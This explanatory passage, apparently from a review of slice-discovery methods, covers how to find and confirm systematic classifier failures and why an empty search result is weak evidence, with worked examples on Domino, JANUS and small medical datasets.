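Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues build the groups into the network in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026). They send the examples it misclassifies to a separate "hard" branch and retrain, and they use the accuracy on the discovered groups to decide how many branches to add. The hard branches received 82% of the land birds on water and 73% of the blond men, but only 47% of the benign skin lesions without a coloured patch. Worst-group accuracy matched or approached that of the best existing methods.

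Slices are harder to confirm and repair when data are scarce. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested five repair methods on small image datasets with very strong spurious correlations, as a hospital might have. The validation data contained too few examples of the minority groups to choose settings reliably. With only ten images of undrained lungs, for instance, one more correct prediction raises the measured accuracy for that group by 10 percentage points. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds images altered just enough to change the classifier's prediction, was the most consistent method and the only one that needed no group labels.

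### When no slice is confirmed

Domino always returns slices, so finding nothing means that none of them passed the confirming test. This is only weak evidence that the classifier has no systematic failures. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the classifier has a systematic failure. Domino found 36% of the planted slices in its original evaluation, so even if the confirming test never made a mistake, finding nothing would lower that chance only to 0.32/0.82 = 39%.

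The confirming test can miss real slices too. In simulations with the sample sizes of their three audits, Repantis and colleagues found that JANUS confirmed a true gap of 10 percentage points less than 4% of the time. The gap had to be 36 to 47 points to be confirmed in about 80% of simulations. The empty results on MuSiQue and LongBench v2 therefore don't rule out failures that would matter in practice.

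A search can also find nothing when a failure is known to be present. In the tests of *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, the planted slice made up 20% of 300 test images. When the training data was mislabelled and the search used only embeddings of the scan metadata, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. Results improved for every type of embedding when the slice's share rose to 30%. A rarer failure may not appear in the data at all. If it affects one patient in 1,000, a sample of 300 patients has a 74% chance of containing no such patient.

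Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can give a false sense of security, and that embeddings trained on text and images from the web may make failures on under-represented groups harder to find. They advise continuing to run standard evaluations on accurately labelled, representative test data. For groups already known to matter, such as patients without drains, testing the classifier directly also gives an upper limit on its error rate. If the classifier is right about all 50 of 50 randomly chosen patients from a group, its error rate on that group is below about 6% with 95% confidence.
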